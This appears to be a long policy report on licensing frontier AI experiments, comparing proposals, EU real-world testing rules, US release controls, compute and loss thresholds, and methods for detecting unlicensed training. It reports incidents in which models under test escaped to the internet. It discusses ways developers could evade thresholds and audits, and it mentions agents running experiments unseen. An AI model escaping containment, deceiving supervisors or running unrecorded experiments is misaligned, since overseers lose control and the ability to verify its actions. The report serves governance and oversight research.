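Interest in controlling AI development grew in autumn 2026, but the new proposals mostly rely on verification rather than advance approval. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The best argument for waiting until release is that a reviewer then has a finished model to test. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton (2026) proposes a mandatory judgment on whether a model is safe to release. A company couldn't release a model that failed. Sexton points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to make that judgment. He would assign it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, or to licensed private verifiers,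 and he wants evaluation to continue throughout development. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million. If the government can't yet afford to examine finished models, it is hardly ready to review every proposal for a new one.

Supporters of transparency rules think it is too early to know what a licence should require. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, says that rules made too soon may entrench bad practices, while waiting for more evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, tries to produce that evidence by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose information about these practices, and giving public bodies ways to check. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation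 (ARI), proposes adding confidential quarterly reports to the federal government on how far AI is automating AI research, with important changes reported within four business days.

A future licensing authority could use these reports to identify which experiments deserve its attention. But the reports can't stop an experiment, and four business days may be too long to wait if one is already going wrong.

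Liability covers even experiments that no official has thought to list. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers in small projects as well as large ones, and nobody has to wait for permission. Liability deters the worst accidents least, because no company can pay damages greater than its worth. Carpenter and Ezell note that many industries have both liability and approval, so governments don't have to choose between them. The FRONTIER Act would weaken liability in one respect, by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assess.

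Private governance appeals to people who think companies and specialist auditors can keep up with the technology better than a public agency. It may also keep safety decisions away from politicians. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes leading AI companies' voluntary commitments with the White House as a step towards self-regulation, but notes unanswered questions. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to hire the outside auditors they promised. The usual objection is that an auditor paid by the company may be too easy on it. Auditors could still help a licensing authority as extra inspectors, especially if the authority chose them.

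An article in War on the Rocks proposes something between these approaches and a licence. Congress would create a body to review frontier models and a narrow emergency power to act on its findings, with strict time limits and court review. The government would have to justify every restriction, which protects developers from arbitrary decisions but also allows an experiment to begin while its danger is still uncertain. The proposal's supporters and people who want licences disagree mainly about whether that is acceptable.

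### How much of a review system exists on paper?

These proposals offer very little for a licence covering one described experiment. Belfield gives the clearest account of what a developer might submit for a frontier run, and only MIRI's draft sets a deadline for the decision. None has a protocol review procedure as complete as the HFEA's.

The proposals cover dangerous-capability research even less. A compute threshold covers large training runs, but a test of hacking ability can use an existing model and very little extra computation. If Claude already had a training licence from ControlAI's proposed regulator, Anthropic would not have needed a new one for its tests of the model.

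| Proposal | What triggers review | What the developer provides | Who decides | Deadline | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | A frontier run, above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 | Safety case | Unnamed regulator | None given | Run should not start |
| ControlAI | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk and shutdown plans | New US regulator, or AISI in Britain | None given | No procedure given |
| Smith | Developing a frontier model | Security measures and regular tests | Existing department or new agency | None given | No procedure given |
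| Carpenter and Ezell | Left open | Test results | FDA-style regulator | None given | Next step blocked |
| MIRI's draft | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP; larger runs banned, with exceptions | Code, estimated computation, access to data | International technical body | 30 days, extendable | Run may not start |
| FRONTIER Act | Company size and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Ownership and contact details | Nobody; registration only | Does not apply | Does not apply |

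## What do governments already approve, and how has that gone?

The proposals for approving training runs have not been put into practice, but officials already decide some AI cases one at a time. In the European Union, a company needs approval before it tests certain AI systems on the public. In the summer of 2026, the United States government influenced who could use the newest models, under rules it did not publish. Neither system covers frontier training runs or dangerous-capability research in the laboratory, but they are the best evidence so far of what happens when officials judge AI work case by case.

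### Testing AI on the public in Europe

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. A developer that wants to try such a system on real people before selling it can do so in a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that a public authority supervises. Outside a sandbox, the developer must follow Article 60 of the Act, which is the nearest thing in AI law to an experiment licence.

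The developer first writes a "real-world testing plan", which is effectively a protocol. It must describe the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration, and how the developer will monitor it. The developer submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the test will happen. That authority must approve both the plan and the test.

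If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the law treats its silence as approval. Some countries' national law doesn't allow tacit approval, so developers there have to wait for a decision. A developer could therefore start a test in one member state while still waiting for permission to run the same test in another.

A test may last no longer than necessary, and six months at most. The developer can extend it by another six months without a second approval, by notifying the authority in advance and explaining why, so a test approved for six months may last a year.

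Participants normally have to give informed consent. The developer must first tell them about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause, according to *Article 61*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the consent rules. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not harm participants, whose data must be deleted afterwards.

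Someone must also be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. If experimental software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer can reconsider the application. A comparable remedy is hard to imagine for a frontier model whose weights have been stolen, or for an agent that has already broken into another company's computers.

After the test starts, the authority can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. The developer must report serious incidents and then fix the problem at once, suspend the test until it is fixed, or end the test. The developer is also liable under existing law for any damage. Under Article 76 of the same Act, an authority that objects to a test must give its reasons and explain how the developer can challenge the objection.

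This procedure is fairly complete, and more so than any of the proposals for frontier AI. Its weak point is tacit approval, which protects companies from slow officials by shifting the risk of delay to the public. If silence had counted as approval at the HFEA, about two-thirds of its genetic-condition applications in 2025-26 would have gone through automatically. Tacit approval may be acceptable for recruitment software, where someone can undo a bad decision, but it would be a strange default for an experiment that a regulator wanted to review because its effects might be irreversible.

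### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators accepted that delays in producing technical standards and establishing national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

The Omnibus rewrote only the first two paragraphs of Article 60, so that the article also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. It left the approval procedure unchanged, including the 30-day rule, the six-month limit and the protections for participants.

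The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets each country choose whether to allow real-world tests of AI in another group of products, including vehicles, aircraft and machinery. If a country allows them, the developer and the authority must agree on a testing plan. Most of Article 60's conditions also apply, but not tacit approval or the requirement that the AI's decisions be reversible. Leaving out reversibility makes sense, because a car that has braked too late can't undo that. Requiring an agreed plan also seems wise for such tests, since it should prevent them from going ahead just because the authority didn't respond.

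Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties it helps developers prepare for. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Each country also has until August 2027 to set up a sandbox.

Until the duties apply, a company can sell a recruitment tool without meeting them, so it has little reason to ask permission to test whether the tool would comply. The rule is only four months old and few companies need it yet, so it is too early to tell how often authorities miss the deadline or whether they ever refuse.

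According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, the EU created this route partly to get high-risk systems developed and onto the market faster. Companies that get approval can legally test a product on the public before it complies with the Act. A licence for frontier training would instead require approval for something developers can already do without it, so they would probably be much less cooperative.

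### Does the research exemption cover frontier tests?

Article 60 does not apply to most research because the Act exempts it. The main exemption, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, covers research, testing and development of an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers systems and models developed and used only for scientific research.

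The boundary between laboratory and real-world testing can be hard to find. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a paper on medical AI, suggests that purely technical checks may still count as development, while use connected with a clinical purpose may count as a real-world test. It also describes ways a developer might try to get round the rules, such as running the test abroad, feeding live data into a simulation or splitting a model across several systems.

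*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work, so those who assume they are exempt may not be. A licensing system for AI experiments would need a clearer boundary, because researchers would have to know before starting whether they needed a licence.

The test-environment incidents of 2026 fit the Act's categories poorly. Anthropic's hacking tests reached the real internet, but Article 60 probably didn't require anyone to approve them. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant partly to check whether it complies with the law. An evaluation that reaches the internet by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

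The European Commission may have another way to regulate these tests. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks that come from developing a model as well as from releasing or using it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

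Some lawyers disagree. They think the research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The wording gives them a good argument, especially about the prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which on a literal reading might have stayed exempt forever. But if the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the mention of development in Article 55 applies to little except further work on models already on the market. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

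### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave documents to its AI Office voluntarily. The office thought the documents were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin.

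Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests on 9 October without naming the companies. They covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On the same day, the Commission's panel of independent scientific experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

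Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc notes that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Procedural rules for any investigation took effect on 10 August. They cover the choice of independent experts, access to the model, the company's right to answer preliminary findings and its access to the file. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces them in full.

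But this enforcement comes after the event. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and in December the Commission was still deciding whether to investigate. A fine could make developers more careful next time, but no European official had the job of approving or refusing the tests before they began.

### How Washington became involved in releases

American officials intervened at a different point. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* starts its account in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. At this stage the companies decided who could use the models.

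President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, it set up a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before deploying a frontier model, along with measures to improve the government's own cyber defences and direct resources against criminal misuse of AI. The order's opening, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

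Ten days later, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both from public access.

OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, and said the government had asked it to start that way. It had also told the government who those partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release.

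The government's role grew in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report of 17 July, in which two people familiar with the matter said the administration was using a programme called Gold Eagle to dictate which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval.

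At the end of the month, the voluntary framework that the June order had called for was nearly ready. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the framework was really voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had been allowed to see it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

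### How long did the reviews take?

GPT-5.6 is the only one of these cases whose start and end dates are public. It went from a limited preview to permission for a broad launch in 12 days. That is shorter than the 30 days in Article 60 or the 90 days that the new American policy on dangerous biology allows reviewers.

The true figure is longer, because OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before the preview. This is also only one case, and it ended in approval. Nobody outside knows whether officials tested the model during those 12 days, asked OpenAI to change anything or simply deliberated.

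Anthropic's case has no comparable timetable. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, so the June controls did not keep the Fable line from the public permanently. Because the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, outsiders could not check what standard, if any, a new model had to meet.

### Voluntary cooperation or a licence without rules?

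The White House says it doesn't license or approve releases. The June order states that it doesn't require preclearance, and when CNBC reported that officials were controlling access in July, the White House called participation "voluntary".

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare and Center for American Progress articles, thinks the word means very little. He argues that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and together these decisions amount to licensing. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's models off the market.

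The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a regular critic of the president, so its claims warrant some scepticism. But Conner concedes that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. He worries more that officials could abuse a secret process, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model and not the other, or by delaying a company while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened.

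He also points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Department of Defense had been trying since February to designate a "supply chain risk". The export controls may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the officials could easily show whether the company had been treated fairly.

The administration had a good argument for acting quickly in June and for keeping some technical details secret. Mythos arrived before any suitable law did, and a government that suddenly learns of a model with dangerous hacking abilities can't wait a year for Congress. Publishing exactly which abilities cause concern might also help attackers. But this doesn't explain why the whole framework had to stay secret in October, when the government could at least have published its deadlines and a way to appeal.

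Whether this counts as licensing depends partly on the decision in question. Export controls have the force of law, so the order against Mythos and Fable was a binding prohibition. OpenAI received only a request, which left it with no formal decision to challenge in court. Conner wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be one version of this.

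These decisions all concerned existing models, and mostly who could use them. They are weak evidence of whether officials could judge a protocol for a training run, where there is no finished model to examine. They do show what applicants face when officials decide case by case without written rules. A company testing recruitment software in Europe can look up what to submit, how long the authority has to decide and what happens if it objects, but OpenAI's staff had no public document that explained any of this before they launched GPT-5.6. Researchers would be in the same position if a licensing authority started work before publishing its procedure, and they would have to ask permission far more often than companies release models.

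### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was more public. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI in general. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

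The commitments now have deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Published dates are an improvement on the summer because outsiders can at least see whether the companies meet them. The standards may matter more than the auditors. They could help prevent incidents like those of 2026 if they require companies to isolate test machines properly and monitor their agents. But they would apply to experiments in general, and a company could still start any particular one without asking the government.

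## What would count as one experiment, and how would an unlicensed one be found?

Any law that required permission for a particular AI experiment would have to say where the experiment begins and ends. The 14-day limit does this well for embryos because human embryos develop at much the same speed in every laboratory, so the number of days closely tracks the stage of development that Parliament cared about. A scientist can't avoid the limit by growing an embryo for ten days in one laboratory and ten in another, since both periods count toward it. A better culture medium may keep an embryo alive for longer, but it doesn't make a 13-day embryo more advanced.

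AI development has no such clock. A law could instead require a license based on the amount of training computation, the abilities the developer expects, the type of task the model trains on, or how much freedom the model has during a test. Computation is the easiest of these to measure, so most of the proposals start with it.

### Adding up a training run

A developer can estimate the computation for pretraining before it begins. The usual rule of thumb is six operations for each weight the model uses and each token (a fragment of text) it trains on. For a model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens, that gives:

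6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just under 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. Biden's order also covered data centres with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A data centre running at that speed would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days.

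Suppose a law requires a licence for training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer plans to use half as much again, in three stages.

| Stage | Computation in this stage (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Further pretraining on new text, starting from the same weights | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

If the law counts each run separately, the developer never needs a licence. If it counts all the computation that went into the weights, the total passes the threshold a quarter of the way through the second stage, so the developer must apply before starting that stage. The EU AI Act also counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, but it does so to decide which models create extra duties for their developers, not to license runs.

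A cumulative count deals with splitting a run and continuing from an earlier model, but it also captures every later version of a model that has crossed the threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. A hospital that adapted such a model to read medical records might add only 5 × 10²³ FLOP and still need a frontier training licence.

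Legislators could fix this by requiring a new application only when the extra training exceeded, say, 10% of the total at the last licence. They would have to add up all the extra training since then, or a developer could add 9% again and again without reapplying. Even then, a small amount of extra training can matter a great deal if its purpose is to teach the model something dangerous, and a percentage threshold wouldn't separate that from the hospital's project.

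Distillation is harder to handle. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and can get comparable abilities with much less computation. The student in this example might take only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the law ignores the teacher's computation, the developer can move much of a licensed model's ability into an unlicensed one. Counting it would require developers to trace every piece of AI-written text in their training data, and the internet is full of such text. It would be more practical to count the teacher's computation only when the developer deliberately used the teacher to generate the data. An inspector would then have to examine how the developer made the data as well as add up the computation.

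A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to this computation. It gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try many answers. Under a 10²⁶ rule, the model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need no licence, however the law counted its training.

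### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the low end, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is still a very large training run. At the high end, it would take 2.8 × 10²², roughly one seven-hundredth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. This range is too wide for legislators to set a sensible timetable in law for lowering the threshold.

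The true rate might be lower than the range suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together these give a 44-fold gain in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and some important improvements have different effects at larger scales, so this may not be a good guide to the frontier. Even so, their result about data is a problem for a compute threshold, because a developer can make a model more capable by choosing better text, without using more compute.

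In November 2026 OpenAI published rare frontier data, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

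Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

The chart plots loss against dates, so it can't establish that OpenAI found much better algorithms in 2026 or that compute thresholds are already obsolete. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks it partly did. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research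 at once and used spare computing power. If that is right, a compute threshold would catch the larger runs but miss the research, which could make a run of unchanged size suddenly much more capable.

The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, and says the company admits its text sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

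The flat part of the curve matters just as much for a licensing law. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering. GPT-4o and o3 would have looked very similar to a regulator who checked only pretraining, because their pretraining loss was roughly the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

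The reverse happened in 2026, when loss improved abruptly but two broader indexes of ability stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### Could the limit be on loss instead?

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI. A licensing authority could similarly have the developer forecast the loss in its protocol and require it, under the licence, to stop the run if the measured loss fell below an agreed figure. That would give a training run an end point a little like the 14-day limit in embryo research. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would also account for better algorithms and data.

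But loss measures only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replying on Anthropic's behalf with the company's own loss curve. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's post, adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and to spend the waiting time finding better training methods. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during reinforcement learning.

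A developer could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss is infinite, yet it might be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones exist. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They still support a limit because it would slow development and people could improve the rules later.

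Loss would work better as a licensing trigger alongside computation than instead of it. A developer would apply for a license if it expected to cross either threshold, so a company with a new method couldn't avoid review just by keeping its run small. The authority would need a secret set of test text that every company had to use. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make one fairly easily. Neither threshold would catch a small amount of later training for a dangerous purpose.

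### Ability, task and access

Expected ability would make a poor boundary, even though it is what people worry about, because developers can't forecast it reliably enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that researchers lack a strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what goes into its training, and that nobody can yet prove a finished model is incapable of something. Cautious developers would therefore apply for everything, and optimistic ones could honestly say they expected no danger. Ability makes more sense as a condition in the licence, with tests at set points during the run and a duty to stop if the model passes them.

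The type of task is easier to specify in advance. A developer knows whether it is about to reward a model for breaking into computers, because someone has to build the exercises and the scoring system. Scher gives the example of a rule limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. An inspector could check that, but so low a limit would also restrict ordinary coding assistants. A narrower rule would restrict less legitimate work but miss more dangerous experiments, since a model that becomes very good at programming will probably become better at hacking too.

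For tests of existing models, the model's access matters most. A law could require a licence before anyone connected a model without safeguards to the internet or to machines outside the laboratory, or gave it passwords. But Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, so it wouldn't have applied for a licence. The law would have to define access by what the machines could actually connect to and require the developer to check this before every series of tests. Such a check would probably have found Anthropic's misconfiguration, but not OpenAI's software flaw.

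### A trial list

Task and access can be combined in a list of named experiments, much as American law requires approval for certain "restricted experiments" with dangerous pathogens. A first version for AI might require a licence for:

- training a model on data chosen to teach it how to make a biological or chemical weapon
- rewarding a model in training for breaking into computer systems
- removing a frontier model's safeguards and giving it tools, to find out how much harm it could do
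- training a model to deceive its supervisors or copy itself to other machines

To test whether someone could turn an ordinary model into a weapons adviser, a laboratory might train an existing model on hazardous biology data and measure how much more help it gives. This experiment is the first item on the list, so the laboratory must apply for a license. A compute threshold that exempted small additions would miss the experiment because it is only a fine-tuning run.

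The wording would still cause arguments, because a group designing vaccines may use many of the same papers and could truthfully say it hadn't chosen them to teach anyone about weapons. The law could avoid some of these arguments by describing the data instead of the purpose. For instance, it could cover detailed methods for producing any of the outcomes in the 2026 federal policy on pathogen research, such as making a virus spread more easily. The vaccine designers might then need a licence too, but they would know whether they did.

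An ordinary safety evaluation should be able to go ahead without a licence, and usually it could. If a tester puts several thousand dangerous questions to a public model with its safeguards on and counts the refusals, no item on the list applies. But testers often remove the safeguards, as Anthropic did in its hacking tests. Those models also had tools, so the third item would cover the tests even though the company regarded them as part of its normal evaluations. Given what happened, review seems reasonable. But the list would then cover a good deal of routine safety work, and changing one setting could determine whether a test needs a licence.

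The list does not cover the third case at all, in which a developer has AI agents search for better training methods. The agents change the training code, train a small model, keep the change if the loss improves, and try again. They use harmless text and don't break into anything. A thousand runs of 10²¹ FLOP each total 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the threshold in the earlier example, and the runs are counted together only if the law adds up runs that produce different models.

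Yet this search could matter more than the other two experiments, because a successful method might make every later training run more powerful and the compute threshold less useful. Small runs can produce serious results. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

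Adding "automated research into training methods" to the list would cover it, but would also cover much of AI companies' routine work, since even choosing the best learning rate for a small model is an automated search. A better rule might cover only projects that exceed a set amount of computation in total and let agents start new experiments without a person approving each one. The licence would then cover the whole programme, as the HFEA's licences do, and the developer would need further approval to raise the budget or give the agents more freedom. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but a developer could tell whether a project needed a licence.

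### Finding a large run

Secret embryo research would require embryos from patients. These normally come through a clinic that the HFEA also licenses and inspects, so another organisation should have a record of the supply. The researcher would also need premises that inspectors can visit. An AI developer needs chips, electricity and a building, but it can copy a model's weights to as many places as it likes without obtaining them from another organisation.

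Large runs are still hard to hide. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts by spotting their cooling equipment, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a reasonable figure for training, that many would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would need a bigger site. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so sites too small to be found reliably will be able to complete such a run faster.

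Officials could also track chips from the factory, since TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15%. Epoch relied on public information and looked only for large sites, so a government that could demand sales records should do much better.

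A domestic licensing authority can easily find the buildings, because it already knows where OpenAI and Google have most of their computers. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Reporting by data centres would help here. At the same speed as before, a site with 50,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the developer has declared 2 × 10²⁵ for training and 10²⁵ for serving customers, inspectors can ask about the other 2 × 10²⁵. The explanation may be innocent, such as idle chips or a failed run, but the developer should have logs to prove it. Inspectors could check the logs by rerunning parts of the declared training and comparing the results.

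*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways governments could make such checks harder to fool. Chips could record their own activity, and separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips or measure their power use. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could provide further evidence. Baker and colleagues designed all six methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The technical methods still have unsolved problems, and a determined cheat could probably get round them today. The methods that rely on people are available now.

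Most of this research is about treaties, where each government fears that another is hiding a project it fully supports. A national authority dealing with companies has an easier job because it can search offices, take evidence under oath and prosecute executives who lie. It could also station inspectors permanently at the largest developers. Scher notes that the United States has done this at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

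### Finding a small one

Inspection works much less well for small experiments. Many useful discoveries took 10²¹ FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth of that data centre's monthly total, so an inspector comparing totals would never notice an experiment of that size. A developer could also run it elsewhere on eight H100s in under four days. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that size. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a month, and the site would use around a megawatt, far too little for satellites to find it reliably.

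Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Controls on chips the authorities already know about can keep working for longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes watching the black market and having officials pose as chip buyers or sellers. This might catch smugglers, but not a researcher using a few chips an employer bought legally.

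Unlicensed dangerous-capability tests are especially difficult to find because many involve running a model rather than training one. To prove that nobody had done such a test, a company would have to account for everything its models had been asked to do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a complete check of this sort is difficult and might require new or modified chips.

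The remaining ways to find an unlicensed experiment are through records and people. Anthropic found its six break-ins by reviewing its own logs, which suggests that a law requiring companies to keep complete logs of tests and training would be worthwhile even if inspectors read only a sample. Scher suggests using AI to screen a company's code and experiment records for forbidden work, so that human inspectors would see only the suspicious parts and fewer trade secrets. The company would still need to show that it had handed over all its records, and the screening model would have to be hard to trick.

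Scher also proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance. This would prevent some accidental violations and make it harder to claim ignorance after an unregistered experiment was found, but it wouldn't stop someone who meant to cheat.

Employees may be the best source of information. They know which experiments are running, and reporting them requires no new technology. Scher points to the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which gives informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret frontier run would need many people to keep quiet for months when any of them could claim a reward, though a small experiment might involve only one or two people.

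As AI agents take over more research, an unlicensed experiment might involve no people. An agent could start one overnight in a company where every human employee was honest, and the only evidence would be in the logs. Scher thinks people would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. A licensing law could reasonably start by forbidding agents to run experiments on any machine that doesn't record what they do.

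## Could reviewers keep up with the number and speed of AI experiments?

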